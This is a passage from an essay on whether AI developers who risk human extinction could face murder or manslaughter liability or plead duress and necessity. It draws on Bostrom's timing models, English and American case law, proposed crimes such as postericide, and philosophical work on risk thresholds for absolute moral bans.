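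His simplest model compares launching such a system now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the probability of failure, launching increases average life expectancy if

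(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, people would face almost certain death in return for a 3% chance of 1,400 years, and their average life expectancy would still rise slightly, from 40 years to 42.

This figure is so high mostly because it assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also accepts that few people would risk immediate death on a coin toss to double their remaining life, so some of his later models give less weight to each extra year.

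He then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a much longer life, so the loss from waiting is about as large as the gain. The best delay is therefore about eight months. With the same rate of progress, it would be 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50% and zero for a starting risk of 5%.

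The tables in the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that some of the answers change drastically with the assumptions. For example, if the risk is 50% and safety never improves, the best choice is to launch at once if all future years count equally, but never to launch if each year counts 3% less than the one before.

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. A leading developer could pause for as long as its lead lasts, though he notes that any lead is currently only a few months. He denies that his analysis implies any particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work underground or towards less scrupulous developers.

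Critics on LessWrong mainly objected that the models count only the interests of people alive now. One pointed out that many people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a life-years calculation omits these wishes. Another objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was defending this perspective as one part of a fuller view, not as correct overall, and that governments in practice care much more about living citizens than about people in the distant future.

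Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One of the LessWrong critics expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration despite its disclaimers. That was a fair prediction, since Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

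The critics are right that Bostrom's conclusion depends mostly on his assumptions, and leaving out all future generations is a very large omission when the subject is extinction. But his basic point still holds, because doing nothing isn't safe for the people now alive.

That someone will die anyway is a poor reason for killing them, since every murder victim would have died eventually, and forty years is a great deal to lose. Bostrom argues instead that the people who bear the risk also stand to gain, as they do in surgery. He does not claim that they would lose little by dying, and his argument does not depend on their dying soon. The comparison with surgery does make consent important, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. When a critic raised this, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably decides and that he was only setting out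 the trade-offs. Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people, and by his own account they should want different things, since the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and the healthy.

### From 10% to 8%

A developer can make a stronger claim than either of these by arguing that building first lowers the total risk. Suppose a company believes that a rival is about to launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that it can prevent that launch by launching its own system first, which has an 8% chance of killing everyone. If the company is right, launching first reduces each person's chance of being killed by two percentage points, which means 160 million fewer deaths on average among eight billion people.

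This is much more like surgery than like the lifeboat. Dudley made Parker's death certain to improve his own chances, whereas the company improves everyone's chances and singles out nobody. The operation in *Re A* combined both kinds of case. It meant certain death for Mary, for Jodie's benefit. Everyone in the company's example is in the position of Jodie, for whom it was ordinary risky surgery that replaced a much larger chance of death with a 6% one.

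Even successful policies of this kind can kill people who would otherwise have lived. If the two systems would fail for unrelated reasons, the company has a 9.2% chance of saving everyone from a disaster that the rival would have caused, and a 7.2% chance of killing everyone when the rival's system would have been safe. The two-point improvement is the difference between these chances. A surgeon takes a similar risk, since some patients who die on the operating table would have recovered without treatment.

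The example depends on some demanding assumptions about the rival:

- **The rival will certainly launch.** If there is only an even chance that it will, the risk without the company is 5%, and the company raises it to 8%. The chance of a launch must be above 80% for the company to reduce the risk at all.
- **Launching first stops the rival.** If the rival launches anyway and its system is just as dangerous as before, the total risk is about 17%. The company's success must have at least a 78% chance of stopping the rival, or the company will have made things worse.
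- **The company does not change the rival's behaviour.** Its entry into the race might make the rival hurry and take less care.
- **There is no safer way to help.** The company might do more good by sharing its safety methods or pressing for an agreement.

The company's 8% risk estimate must also be right, and the company is judging its own work. If several developers estimate their own risks imperfectly, the most overconfident one has the strongest reason to go first.

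The argument can fail even when nobody is overconfident. Suppose two developers would create a total extinction risk of 3% if both took their time. If only one races, the risk is 10%, because nobody is there to restrain it or offer a safer alternative. If both race, it is 8%. A developer who expects the other to race is right to race too, since that cuts the risk from 10% to 8%. But if both reason this way, they raise the risk from 3% to 8%. Each can truthfully say that it reduced the risk, given what the other was doing. The problem grows if more developers launch their own systems and none of them stops the others. Five systems, each with an independent 8% chance of killing everyone, carry a total risk of about 34%.

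Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent from deploying AGI could quite easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. A developer with a new safety technique might therefore launch sooner, leaving the world no safer than before.

In the two-developer example, neither developer has a reason to race if it trusts the other to hold back, because racing alone would raise the risk from 3% to 10%. Developers who sincerely believe the argument for building first should therefore want a verifiable agreement more than they want to win.

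## Does running a risk of death count as killing under the bar?

In England, running a risk of death does not count as killing under the bar. The bar covers murder and attempted murder, and a person who takes a small chance of killing people commits neither, however many might die. If people do die, the likely charge is manslaughter, and duress is almost certainly a defence to that. Some American states define murder more widely, so the bar there can apply to someone who never meant to hurt anybody.

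### Why a small chance is not intention

Murder in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), the defendant had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that they could still convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they did. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Lord Steyn said that the judge should have asked the jury whether Woollin foresaw serious injury as virtually certain, and that the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and so between murder and manslaughter.

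Judges had not always drawn the line there. In *Hyam*, in the 1970s, a woman burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, but the three applied different tests. One required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third required only that she had realised there was a serious risk. On that last view, a developer who publicly estimates a 5% chance of mass death might well be a murderer if the deaths occur, and so come under the bar. The Lords narrowed the test in 1985. A year later the Court of Appeal heard the case of Nedrick, who had done almost exactly what Hyam did. He had poured paraffin through a front door, set it alight and killed a child. The court reduced his murder conviction to manslaughter and introduced the test of virtual certainty that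 Steyn approved in *Woollin*.

Steyn accepted that this test lets some very dangerous people escape a murder conviction. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. Steyn did not think this caused much difficulty, because the terrorist would be guilty of manslaughter and the judge could still impose a life sentence.

A 5% chance of killing everyone is far short of virtual certainty. The number of possible victims doesn't change this, because the test concerns only how likely the deaths are.

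The test can give strange results when a risk affects people separately. Suppose a factory owner exposes 10,000 people to a poison that gives each an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Ten people will die on average, and the chance that everyone survives is about 1 in 22,000. On a literal reading of *Woollin*, a jury could find that the owner intended somebody's death, though prosecutors do not normally treat industrial risks as murder. The developer's gamble would cause 400 million deaths on average, but even one death is unlikely, because the system kills either everyone or no one. Under the test, the factory owner is therefore closer to murder than the developer, although the developer's gamble is far worse.

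### The crimes outside the bar

The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) says that duress is a defence to every crime except murder and attempted murder. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, adds an exception for treason involving the death of the sovereign. Lord Bingham was less definite in *R v Hasan* (2005), the same case as *R v Z*, and wrote only that duress is "perhaps" no defence to some forms of treason. The exception can matter even if nobody dies, since plotting the monarch's death is itself treason, but a developer who endangers the King along with everyone else is not plotting his death.

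Conspiracy to murder is a better test of how far the bar extends. People who conspire to murder have agreed that somebody should die, so they are usually more to blame than people who take a small risk. In *R v Ness and Awan*, reported in 2011, Mr Justice McCombe nevertheless held that two men accused of this crime could plead duress. Prosecutors' guidance treats that as the law, although it is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts.

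In *Caryn Moss v The King* (2023), an appeal from the Bahamas, the Privy Council left open whether duress can be a defence to conspiracy to murder when the murder takes place. Moss had driven a protected witness to a dead-end street in Nassau, where a gang shot him. She told the police that one of the gang had threatened her. The Bahamian appeal court held that duress was no defence in such a case, because the country's penal code then punishes the conspirators as murderers. The Privy Council thought there were arguments both ways. It dismissed Moss's appeal against conviction because she had had time to go to the police, or could simply have not collected the victim.

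Lord Lane, who heard *Gotts* in the Court of Appeal before it reached the Lords, had defended treating conspiracy differently from attempted murder. He said conspiracy is generally a stage further from the completed crime, but admitted that any line would produce anomalies. Even if a higher court overruled *Ness*, the bar would still not cover people who only take risks, such as a reckless driver or developer, because they hope nobody will die, whereas a conspirator to murder intends a death.

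English decisions on whether duress is a defence to manslaughter are hard to find. The general rule implies that it is, and unlawful dangerous act manslaughter, which a person commits by causing a death through another crime, gives a further reason to think so. Suppose a gunman forces a man to burn down a warehouse that both believe to be empty, and a sleeping intruder dies. If duress excuses the arson, there is no crime on which to base the manslaughter.

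The California Supreme Court reasoned in the same way in *Anderson* about felony murder, a rule under which a death during certain serious crimes is murder even if nobody intended it. It said that if duress excuses a defendant for a kidnapping, the defendant cannot be guilty of felony murder based on it. In worrying that a defendant might use duress twice, the judges also assumed that duress is a defence to manslaughter, though they did not need to decide this.

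### Escaping danger by car

The first modern English cases on duress of circumstances involved drivers who broke the law to escape danger. In *R v Willer* (1986), a driver escaped from a threatening gang of youths by driving over the pavement and into a shopping precinct. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have been allowed to consider duress as a defence to reckless driving, even though the youths had not ordered him to drive there.

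*R v Conway* (1988) gave the defence of duress of circumstances its name. According to *Duress in English law*, a man with a shotgun had recently attacked Conway's passenger. When the passenger saw two men running towards the car, he screamed at Conway to drive off, and Conway did. The men were plain-clothes police officers. The court said that Conway could plead the defence if he had driven as he did to avoid death or serious injury, whether lawyers called it duress or necessity.

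*R v Martin* (1988) differs slightly because Martin's driving was illegal but not dangerous. According to a case note on *Regina v Pommell*, he drove while disqualified because his stepson had overslept and his wife was threatening suicide unless he took the boy to work. The Court of Appeal allowed him to use the defence, and said that a defendant's response must be reasonable and proportionate to the danger.

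In *R v Cairns* (1999), the risk Cairns took led to a serious injury. A drunk man had climbed onto the bonnet of his car. Cairns was frightened of the man's friends and drove off with the man still there, and the man fell under the wheels. The Court of Appeal allowed Cairns's appeal because the trial judge had suggested that the danger must be real, when a reasonable belief in it was enough.

Nobody died in these cases, but a death should not have removed the defence unless the driver intended to kill or seriously injure someone. If Conway had hit a pedestrian as he fled, his state of mind would have been the same whether the pedestrian lived or died, and he could have pleaded duress either way. The law is less consistent with a man whom a gang forces to stab someone, because he loses the defence if his victim dies.

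This helps a developer only to a limited extent, because the drivers endangered a few people briefly to escape an imminent danger. Courts have also required a close link between the threat and the crime. In *R v Cole* (1994), a moneylender threatened Cole and his girlfriend with violence unless he repaid a loan, so he robbed several building societies. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, he could not plead duress because the lender had demanded money but had not told him to rob anyone.

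### A reasonable risk is not reckless

People who take risks may not need a defence, because recklessness means taking an unreasonable risk. A surgeon knows that an operation may kill her patient, but she is not reckless if it offers the patient the best chance of living. The danger of not operating makes her decision reasonable, so she does not need to plead necessity.

In a consultation that opened in June, the Law Commission (2026) proposed a separate category of reckless manslaughter with three conditions:

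- The defendant caused someone's death.
- The defendant knew of a risk of causing death or serious injury.
- Taking the risk was unreasonable, given the circumstances as the defendant "knew or believed them to be".

According to *Homicide Offences*, the Law Commission's summary of its proposals, lawyers disagree about whether reckless manslaughter already exists separately from gross negligence manslaughter. The Commission wants a separate category because many people regard reckless killing as one of the most serious kinds.

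The third condition would let defendants make most of the arguments they might otherwise make through necessity. It is also easier for them than duress. Jurors could consider any good reason for the risk, including a race between companies that had gone on for years. They would have to judge the developer on the facts as she believed them, even if she foolishly believed a rival was about to launch, whereas duress requires a reasonable belief.

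But the jury would decide whether a 5% risk was reasonable on the facts as she believed them, and her own opinion that it was worth taking would not settle the matter. The company described earlier launches a system with an 8% chance of killing everyone to stop a rival from launching one with a 10% chance. If it honestly believed that the rival would otherwise launch and that there was no safer option, jurors might well find its launch reasonable, because it made everyone safer. A company would have a much weaker case if it believed only that its rival would otherwise take the same risk and earn the profits.

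An unreasonable mistake about the facts might still lead to a conviction for gross negligence manslaughter. The Law Commission would require an existing duty of care to the victim, a negligent breach of it, a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable, and conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". It's not clear that an AI developer owes such a duty to everyone on Earth, or that jurors would call a disputed 5% risk obvious. The company itself could be charged with corporate manslaughter, which only organisations can commit, but it would have trouble pleading duress on its own account because a company cannot fear for its life.

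Duress can still excuse an unreasonable risk if the pressure was too great for an ordinary person to resist. If a gunman forces a lorry driver to speed through a crowded market, it may be unreasonable for the driver to endanger dozens of people to save himself. He would then be reckless, but a jury could still excuse him. An English defendant who has taken a risk can therefore argue first that it was justified and then, if that fails, that the threat excuses it, whereas a murderer can make neither argument under the bar.

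Law reform could move the boundary between the offences. In 2006 the Law Commission recommended that second-degree murder should include killings by people who intended to cause some injury, or a fear or risk of injury, and knew there was a serious risk of causing death. A developer who hoped to harm nobody would probably have lacked that intention. The 2026 proposals would require an intention to kill or seriously injure for both degrees of murder, so people who merely take risks would stay outside the bar.

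### When recklessness is murder

Many American states also convict people of murder for extremely reckless killings. The standard example is a 1946 Pennsylvania case in which James Malone, seventeen, suggested a game of "Russian poker" to his thirteen-year-old friend William Long. According to PastPaperHero's *Commonwealth v. Malone*, Malone pointed a revolver at Long and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later. Malone said he had loaded the cartridge where he thought it would not fire, and had not meant to hurt his friend. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder, and the judge sentenced him to between five and ten years.

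The revolver had five chambers and one cartridge, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Commonwealth v. Malone*. The state's Supreme Court put the chance of the gun going off at 60% or more, apparently by counting three pulls out of five. That is right if nobody spun the cylinder between pulls, but if someone had spun it each time, the total chance would have been about 49%. Either way, the first pull carried a risk of only 20%. The judges would probably not have thought much better of Malone if the gun had fired then, so the court's figure is not a minimum for murder.

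A 5% risk is like one pull of the trigger on a revolver with one of its twenty chambers loaded. The developer's gamble is far worse than Malone's because it endangers far more people, but Malone's only reason was amusement. Under the Model Penal Code, reckless killing is murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life, and recklessness requires a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer can therefore argue, much as in England, that she had a good reason for taking the risk. But if the jury rejects her reason, she may be guilty of murder, and in states with the common-law bar she cannot then plead duress.

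In California she could still use a threat as evidence that she lacked the conscious disregard for life that implied malice requires. The California Supreme Court stressed that this followed from the definition of the crime, not from any special rule about duress. For the same reason, a threat can show that a killer acted without premeditation, and so reduce first-degree murder to second-degree.

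Such evidence helps reckless defendants less than the judges suggested. The driver whom robbers force at gunpoint to drive recklessly shows conscious disregard if that means knowing about the danger and going ahead, and the gun makes no difference. But if it means not caring whether people die, the gun is strong evidence in his favour. His liability for murder would depend on which meaning the jurors had in mind. Justice Kennard would let him plead duress directly, which is clearer and fairer.

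### One release under four laws

Suppose armed men enter a laboratory and threaten to shoot an engineer unless she releases an AI system at once. She cannot escape or call for help. She correctly believes that the system has a 5% chance of killing ten million people and a 95% chance of harming nobody, and she releases it.

| Law | If nobody dies | If ten million people die |
|---|---|---|
| England | Perhaps public nuisance; she may plead duress | Manslaughter; she may plead duress |
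| California | No general crime of endangering life; she may plead duress to narrower charges | Perhaps implied-malice murder; she may not plead duress, but the threat is evidence about malice |
| New York | Reckless endangerment; she may plead duress | Perhaps extreme-indifference murder; she may plead duress |
| Germany | Perhaps attempted homicide; she may ask to be excused | Perhaps intentional homicide; she may ask to be excused |

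German law appears to be the reverse of English law here. German courts can treat a killing as intentional if the person foresaw that someone might die and accepted that risk, so they might treat the engineer as an intentional killer. But they could still excuse her under section 35, because German law has no bar on excusing a killing.

A defendant who is allowed to plead duress may still fail. English judges ask both whether an ordinary person would have resisted the threat and whether the act was proportionate to it. Jurors who considered only the first question might well acquit the engineer, since refusal meant certain death and obedience would probably harm nobody. But the release causes 500,000 deaths on average, which is far too many to be proportionate to saving one person. There is little authority on a risk this large.

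If we replace the gunmen with a commercial rival, she loses the defence of duress in every jurisdiction in the table, because nobody is threatening to kill her. In England and the two American states, she could still argue that the risk was reasonable.

### Luck and the missing court

The engineer's act, knowledge and reason are the same whether the system turns out to be harmless or deadly, so whether she has endangered people or killed them depends on chance. In England, the outcome affects her crime and sentence, but she may plead duress either way. In California, it also affects her defence, because she could plead duress to a charge of endangering people but not to a charge of murdering them. Lord Jauncey's objection in *Gotts*, that the availability of duress should not depend on luck, applies better to California's treatment of reckless killers than to England's.

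The engineer could go to prison for life if the system killed ten million people, but no court would survive to try her if it killed everyone. The prospect of punishment for homicide therefore gives her no additional reason to avoid extinction. She could be punished for risking it only under offences that criminalise creating a danger.

Ordinary criminal law already has offences of creating a risk, such as dangerous driving. In England, Parliament created an offence of public nuisance in 2022 that covers intentionally or recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public. The maximum sentence is ten years, and defendants have a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse. Developers could offer competition as their excuse here too. The Model Penal Code has a general offence of recklessly endangering another person, but classes it as a misdemeanour, a minor crime, which seems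 far too lenient for endangering everybody.

Courts have never applied these offences to a risk of extinction. Prosecutors can prove that a driver was dangerous by showing how fast he drove past a school, and jurors know roughly what happens when cars hit children. Nobody has comparable experience of AI causing human extinction, and expert estimates of the danger differ enormously. A developer's own public estimate would be good evidence that she was aware of a risk, but weaker evidence of how large it was.

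### Omnicide and postericide

Two proposals would create an international crime specifically for threats to humanity. One would make omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, a crime distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity. The argument is that new technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses could allow many governments, groups and even individuals to cause extinction.

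Omnicide requires intention, so it would cover someone who builds a virus to kill everyone but not a developer who accepts a 5% risk of that outcome in the hope of curing diseases. Prosecutors could use the law only against people who attempted or planned the crime. A lesser offence, comparable to manslaughter, could cover those who knowingly take a high risk of destroying humanity, but that would be an important addition.

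A definition of omnicide does not by itself settle whether duress is a defence. Courts that followed *Howe* and *Gotts* would presumably refuse it for so grave a crime, but the question would rarely matter, because a person who destroys humanity to save her own life will die with everyone else and gain at most a little time. Necessity could matter more, because someone might claim that extinction was better than permanent tyranny or torture. It would be alarming if the law let one person make that decision for everybody.

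The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed an offence that fits AI developers much better. In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), she defined "postericide" as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". A person can commit it without causing any deaths, by creating or worsening what she calls an extinction mechanism, a process that could quickly kill most people or lead to the death of everyone. Her main examples are a president who wrecks international action on climate change and a company whose scheme for cooling the planet suddenly stops, but she also mentions AI.

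McKinnon argues that this should be an international crime because near extinction would destroy human security, which people need to enjoy any of their other rights. She acknowledges that the offence would be new, since existing international crimes require intention and none consists of endangering people. But national laws already punish reckless endangerment, and she sees no good reason why international law should not. Courts would convict the individuals responsible, not the companies or states they worked for, as they do for other international crimes.

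Her account of recklessness leaves a gap for the racing plea, because it describes reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. On a literal reading, a developer who sincerely believes that competition makes the danger permissible would be innocent because she was mistaken about morality, however bad her reasons. The Law Commission's definition is better here because it uses the defendant's view of the facts but lets the jury decide whether the risk was reasonable.

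AI also fits McKinnon's idea of a serious danger less neatly than climate change does. Following the philosopher Henry Shue, she argues that we need not know the exact probability of a catastrophe if the possible loss is massive, the cost of prevention is not excessive, and the danger has passed a minimum likelihood. But a danger passes that minimum only if we understand well how the loss would happen and the conditions for it are building up. She puts AI among the technological dangers for which there is much less evidence and reliable theory, and a defence lawyer would cite that passage.

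She says that she has written next to nothing about excuses, but her argument leaves room for duress and necessity. She refers to "wrongfully created dangers" and relies on the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that people are criminally liable only if they lack a justification or excuse. Nothing in her proposal suggests a bar like the English one. If states added postericide to the Rome Statute without changing its defences, duress would apply automatically, because the statute doesn't exclude any crime from that defence. The engineer at gunpoint could then plead duress, but would have to show that releasing the system was a reasonable response.

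McKinnon admits that the new crime might weaken international criminal law, which is already fragile, and that powerful people might hide what they were doing and so make the danger worse. The second worry is serious for AI because outside evaluators depend on companies for access. A developer who risked prosecution for publishing a frank estimate of extinction risk would have good reason not to publish one.

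Her comparison with drink-driving suggests a way round this. Prosecutors only have to show that a driver had more alcohol in his blood than the law allows, not that he was likely to crash or knew that he was. A treaty could similarly forbid companies to train systems above a certain size without permission, and prosecutors would not need anyone's estimate of the risk. Developers could then no longer escape conviction by arguing that the risk was reasonable, and would have to rely on duress or necessity, with all the usual conditions. English courts have let drunk drivers plead duress when they were fleeing attackers, but only for as long as the danger lasted. A driver who gets away and then carries on home is guilty, and a company that has been racing for years would struggle to show that it never had a chance to stop.

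## How small must a chance of killing be before an absolute ban stops applying?

The bar in English law depends on intention, so it does not cover people who only risk killing someone. But it also reflects the moral idea that nobody may kill an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Anyone who accepts that idea has to decide what it implies about an act that only might kill. Philosophers have looked for a probability of death at which an absolute ban could sensibly begin, but every candidate has problems.

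### Three places to draw the line

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sees three options for people who think that a certain kind of act is wrong regardless of its consequences:

- The ban applies whenever there is any chance at all that the act is of the forbidden kind.
- The ban applies only when this is certain.
- The ban applies above some risk threshold. Below it, good enough consequences can justify the act.

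An absolute ban on any act that might kill someone would forbid almost everything. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, and it is hard to think of any act that could not possibly lead to a death. If the ban covered only acts that are certain to kill, it would be useless, because hardly anything is certain. Even a man who fires at someone's head from a metre away might have a faulty gun.

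Huemer's own example is the criminal trial. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If courts had to be certain of guilt, they would never convict anyone. If they accept anything less, they know that over thousands of trials they are practically sure to punish some innocent people.

It is hard to say why a 0.1% chance of killing would be acceptable and a 0.2% chance would not, though most people would probably choose a threshold. Legislatures often draw arbitrary lines, and a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is no worse for being a convention. But an absolute moral ban is supposed to bind people whether or not anyone has agreed on a number.

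The English bar mostly avoids the problem because it depends on what the defendant intended. A sniper who tries to shoot a man dead from so far away that he has only a 1% chance of hitting him is guilty of attempted murder if he misses, and cannot plead duress. This emphasis on intention is close to the principle of double effect. It seems to let an absolutist refuse every risk of breaking the rule without being paralysed, because people usually know their own intentions.

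Huemer doubts that they always do, but his more serious objection is that a person may aim at someone without knowing whether that someone is innocent. The absolutist then has to say how likely innocence must be for the ban to apply. This objection hardly affects AI developers, who aim at nobody's death. If the ban covers only intended killing, it does not cover them, and anyone who thinks it should has to say how likely a death must be for the ban to apply.

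### The two skiers

The best-known objection to a threshold comes from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells their 2006 example. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on separate paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The marksman believes he should kill a deliberate attacker to save others, but must never kill someone who endangers them by accident. He does not know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

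Suppose the threshold is 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot the first skier, and he may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, so it seems he may not shoot both.

This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interfere with each other. For example, cutting either the red wire or the blue one might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The principle does apply to the skiers, because shooting one makes no difference to whether the other is innocent.

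The marksman could answer that he should judge each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then imagine that he is good enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. That would be a single act with a 15% chance of killing an innocent person, and it would be very odd if he were allowed to use two bullets but not one.

Alternatively, he could judge the shots together, so that the first uses up most of the risk he may take. Huemer again replies with the example of the courts. Even if judges convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the total risk over millions of trials would far exceed the threshold, and the ban would require the courts to close. If each jury had to count the risks other juries had taken, the standard of proof would rise with every trial. If jurors counted only the risks they had taken themselves, a jury that had already convicted someone with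 a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%.

These results are absurd for juries, but much less so for extinction. A country can survive some wrongful convictions, and they are unavoidable if it is to have courts. Neither is true of a series of AI releases that would almost certainly kill everyone eventually, however small the risk from each. Nor is it absurd that one company's past risks should limit what another may do now, just as the last person to reach a full lift has to wait even if they weigh no more than anyone inside.

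### Counting one person at a time

In 2008, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that the ban protects people individually, so the threshold applies to the risk each person faces. They argued that the first skier can object if the chance that he himself is innocent is too high, but he cannot object to the risk to the second skier. Each skier faces an 8% risk of being wrongly killed, which is below the threshold, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. By the same reasoning, the ban does not rule out courts, because each innocent person has only a small chance of being wrongly convicted.

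Huemer tests this reply with a soldier fighting a just war, who can end it in any of three ways. All of them would save many times more lives than they cost, and the threshold is again 10%:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that all of them are innocent civilians, and otherwise they are all enemy fighters.
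- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

Only the first plan puts anyone over the threshold, since each inhabitant of the ten cities has just a 10% chance of dying. Under this test, a soldier who had to choose between the brother and the cities would have to destroy a city. This is a decisive objection to using individual risk as the only test. One could add a limit on the total number of innocent people likely to die, but it would have to be loose enough to let the marksman shoot both skiers.

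The individual test does not help a developer whose system would kill either everyone or no one, because each person's risk is then as large as the total risk. If the system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, each person has a 5% chance of being killed. With a threshold of 1%, every person on Earth has a valid objection.

The test also fails when someone endangers the same people repeatedly. If the marksman twice took an 8% risk of killing the same innocent man, that man's total risk would be 15%, and the original puzzle would arise again. Huemer concedes that repeated risks to the same person are rarer than risks to different people, so the individual test might be some progress. But every release of a dangerous AI system puts the same eight billion people at risk.

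### A threshold of one half

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary by deriving one from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of success, and more likely to reach at least one level.

Suppose you can have a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, or one that pays $2 if it lands tails. You should take the second, even though the first will turn out better if the coin lands heads. Both give you a 50% chance of winning at least $1, but only the second gives you any chance of $2.

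Tarsney then imagines a man who has tickets to a big game but thinks he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. He cannot reach her to ask. He believes that keeping a promise is better than any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If there is a 50% chance that he promised, his chances of doing at least as well as each possible outcome are:

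| Outcome, from best to worst | If he paints | If he goes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |
| Enjoying the game, having promised nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Painting, having promised nothing | 100% | 50% |
| Breaking a promise | 100% | 100% |

Painting's probability is never lower than the game's and is sometimes higher, so he should paint. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, the game has the higher probability in the second row, 51% to 49%, and he can no longer use the principle to decide. The threshold is therefore 50%. It can be lower if the benefits are also uncertain. For instance, it falls to 40% if there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and he will have a miserable afternoon.

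Tarsney accepts that a 50% threshold is far too high for some bans. For example, a judge should not be content with a 49% chance that the prisoner is innocent. Tarsney offers 50% as a minimum that every absolutist must accept, leaves room for stricter rules, and notes that greater uncertainty about everything else at stake can bring the threshold close to zero.

On its own, though, the simple version would allow a developer to launch a system with a 49% chance of killing everyone. It also assumes that keeping a promise is a supreme achievement, and so, by analogy, is leaving a system switched off when it would have killed everyone. That assumption suits promises better than killing. If holding back is merely neutral, any launch that is not certain to kill offers some chance of a better result, so the principle forbids only launches that are certain to kill.

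Tarsney would judge each choice separately, even when a single movement carries out two choices. If someone presses a button that both sends a friend a white lie and steals money for charity, they have made two decisions. So the marksman may kill both skiers with one bullet, provided he could also have shot just one of them. If he can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice with a 15% risk, and must let twenty people die. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive.

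Tarsney thinks absolutists have to accept something of the kind, and he argues for this by changing a case one step at a time. Suppose a person is allowed to take a 1% risk of killing an innocent stranger to save ten people. Then a thousand people in different places are each allowed to do so. Presumably one person is also allowed to do it a thousand times in her life, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button, though at least one innocent person will then almost certainly die. If that is allowed, it is hard to object when the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or when she learns their names. But then she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save ten thousand, which absolutists say nobody may do. Tarsney thinks they should object at the step where the thousand separate buttons are removed and she has only one choice left.

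That may be the least bad place to stop in his example, but it is a poor rule for extinction. It would allow a company to take a small risk with everyone's life again and again, but forbid a single decision with the same total risk.

### Ranking the wrongs, or capping the benefits

Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees that fixed thresholds fail, and offers a proof. As long as some risks are permissible, enough of them will add up to a risk that is not, so whether the theory permits the same conduct will depend on whether we describe it as one act or many. A fixed threshold is also useless to a person whose every option exceeds it. If he must choose between a 20% and a 60% chance of killing someone, both options are equally forbidden under it.

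He finds two rules that compare the available options and avoid these problems. Under the first, people must choose the option that minimises the wrong they can expect to do, and may consider benefits only to break a tie. This rule is consistent but extremely strict, because the slightest difference in the risk of wrongdoing outweighs any benefit. A developer could never launch a system with even a tiny chance of killing people if leaving it off carried less risk of wrongdoing, no matter how many diseases the system would cure.

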